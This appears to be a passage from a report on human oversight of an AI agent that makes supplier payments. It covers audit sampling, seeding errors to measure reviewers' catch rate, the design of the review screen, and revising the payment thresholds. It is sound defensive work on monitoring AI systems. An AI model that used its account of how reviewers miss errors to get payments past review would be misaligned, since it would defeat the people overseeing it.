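When a company samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results. Suppose it makes 9,000 unreviewed payments based on a tax number and 1,000 based on a name alone. It checks 100 of the first kind and finds no mistakes, then checks 200 of the second and finds 12. The raw error rate is 12 in 300, or 4%, but the weighted estimate for all 10,000 payments is 0.6%. The name-only group has an error rate of about 6%, so its boundary at a 50% catch rate should be $800, not $1,600. The tax-number group's true error rate could still be as high as 3%, even though the company found no mistakes in 100 checks.

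The NHS England framework assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Auditors who used the same approval screen as the reviewers would miss the same errors, so auditors should use stronger evidence, such as a tax number or a call to the supplier.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The company uses audits to measure how often the agent is wrong and seeded errors to measure how often reviewers notice. To seed errors, it replaces the right supplier with a wrong one in some real requests, then counts how many of these the reviewers reject. The software must hold back payment on the altered requests whatever the reviewer clicks, then process the genuine invoices normally.

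About 96 seeded errors give a margin of error of 10 percentage points when the catch rate is near 50%, since 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² is 96. That is precise enough to set the boundary. If the company measures 50% and sets the boundary at $1,600, the best boundary would be $2,000 if the true rate is 40%, or about $1,330 if it is 60%. For each payment between $1,600 and the best boundary, the wrong decision costs at most about $1.20. But 96 errors spread over eight reviewers are too few to identify which reviewers need help, because each would see only 12.

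Seeded errors should look like the agent's real mistakes. If the wrong supplier is obviously unrelated, the measured catch rate will be too high. Reid and colleagues suggest reusing past near misses. They also suggest having someone examine old cases with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. Some seeded cases should leave the right supplier out of the list, since reviewers may catch fewer of those. The company should also spread the errors across the day to see whether the catch rate falls as reviewers tire.

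Adding too many errors can change how people review. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly 50% of mismatched faces when these made up 10% of the cases, but only 25% when they made up half. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. However, Kokje and colleagues cite two studies in which rarity made no significant difference. Mismatches were far more common in most of these experiments than in real life. *You shall not pass* estimates that fewer than 1% of travellers present a fake ID and suggests that laboratory tests with more fakes understate the errors in real screening.

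If 3% of real requests are wrong, seeding another 1% changes the mix only slightly, but reviewers must do 9,600 reviews to see 96 seeded errors. Three people who each do 60 reviews a day would need almost three months. Seeding 3% would take less than one month, but it would double the share of wrong requests and might make the reviewers look more alert than they normally are. A company could start at 3% to get a first estimate of the catch rate, then continue at 1% and see whether the rate drops.

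### A review screen for the Northgate invoice

With a match probability of 0.97 for suppliers matched by name alone, a 50% catch rate and the prices above, the agent pays by itself until the total for a record reaches $1,600. Between $1,600 and $7,100 it sends the case to the review screen, and above $7,100 someone also phones the supplier.

The screen first shows the reviewer the invoice and the candidate suppliers, and the reviewer chooses a supplier, "none of these" or "can't tell". The software saves this answer before showing the agent's choice and exactly what the payment would do, for example, "This would send $2,000 to the account ending 4471. The invoice shows an account ending 8820."

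| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| The reviewer chooses before seeing the agent's choice | Inferred. Studies of clinicians support deciding first, but none involved similar records |
| Candidates appear in random order | Inferred. The fingerprint experiments with reordered lists had mixed results |
| The screen leaves out the match probability and the agent's argument | Partly tested. People caught fewer wrong face matches after hearing that the software was 95% accurate |
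| The account number on the invoice appears beside each one on file | Partly tested. Hossain and colleagues found that people with more evidence approved fewer bad requests |
| The screen quotes the original instruction, states the payment's effect and links to the evidence | Tested as a package on other tasks, but the gain over a plain log was uncertain |
| The screen shows the total already paid to the record and how much the company could recover | Inferred |
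| A second person resolves disagreements | Partly tested. People who had to correct errors themselves reported fewer of them |
| No answer means no payment, and a changed amount or account cancels the approval | Inferred. EU payment authentication has a similar rule about changes |

If the software misreads the invoice, the sentence about the payment's effect could be confident but false, and lead the reviewer to approve a bad payment. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement to its evidence and showing when evidence is missing, but they haven't tested whether people notice when such a summary is wrong. Including a few false summaries among the seeded errors could test this.

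Choosing a supplier from scratch will also take longer than clicking "approve". If the review cost rises from $6 to $9, the catch rate has to rise from 50% to 75% to keep the boundary at $1,600. A company can test the new screen by randomly giving it to half of its reviewers and comparing the two groups' times, catch rates and wrongful rejections.

### Revising the boundary

A company could then keep the boundary up to date with the following steps. Separate studies support some of them, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

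1. Before the agent pays anyone alone, audit its choices in each group, such as tax-number matches and name-only matches, and use the results as the first match probabilities. (Partly tested: the NHS England simulation shows that sampling can reveal bad probabilities.)
2. Measure the catch rate with about 96 seeded errors, along with the review time and the share of right choices that reviewers reject. (The sample size comes from a standard formula. The 1% seeding rate is inferred.)
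3. Calculate the payment limits from the formula, then check that the reviewers have time for the number of cases these limits will send them. (Inferred.)
4. Repeat the audits and the seeding every month, and recalculate the limits. (Inferred.)
5. Lower a limit as soon as an audit finds a cluster of mistakes, but raise it only after several months of good audits, and not because reviewers approve most requests. (Inferred. A limit that is too low wastes a few dollars per review, while one that is too high can lose thousands through a shared fault.)
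6. Start again when the company changes the agent's model, imports a new supplier file or redesigns the screen. (Inferred.)

For the monthly update, Zhou and colleagues outline a simple method in which the company expresses its earlier evidence as counts of right and wrong choices, then adds the new results. If it starts with the equivalent of 97 right and 3 wrong, then audits 200 more choices and finds 10 wrong, its totals become 287 right and 13 wrong. The match probability falls from 97% to 95.7%, and the boundary at a 50% catch rate falls from $1,600 to about $1,100.

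How far the boundary moves depends on the weight given to earlier evidence. If the company had started with the equivalent of 970 right and 30 wrong, the same audit would have lowered the boundary only to $1,440. Zhou and colleagues do not settle which weighting is best. After a change of model, the old results should count for little or nothing because they describe a different agent.
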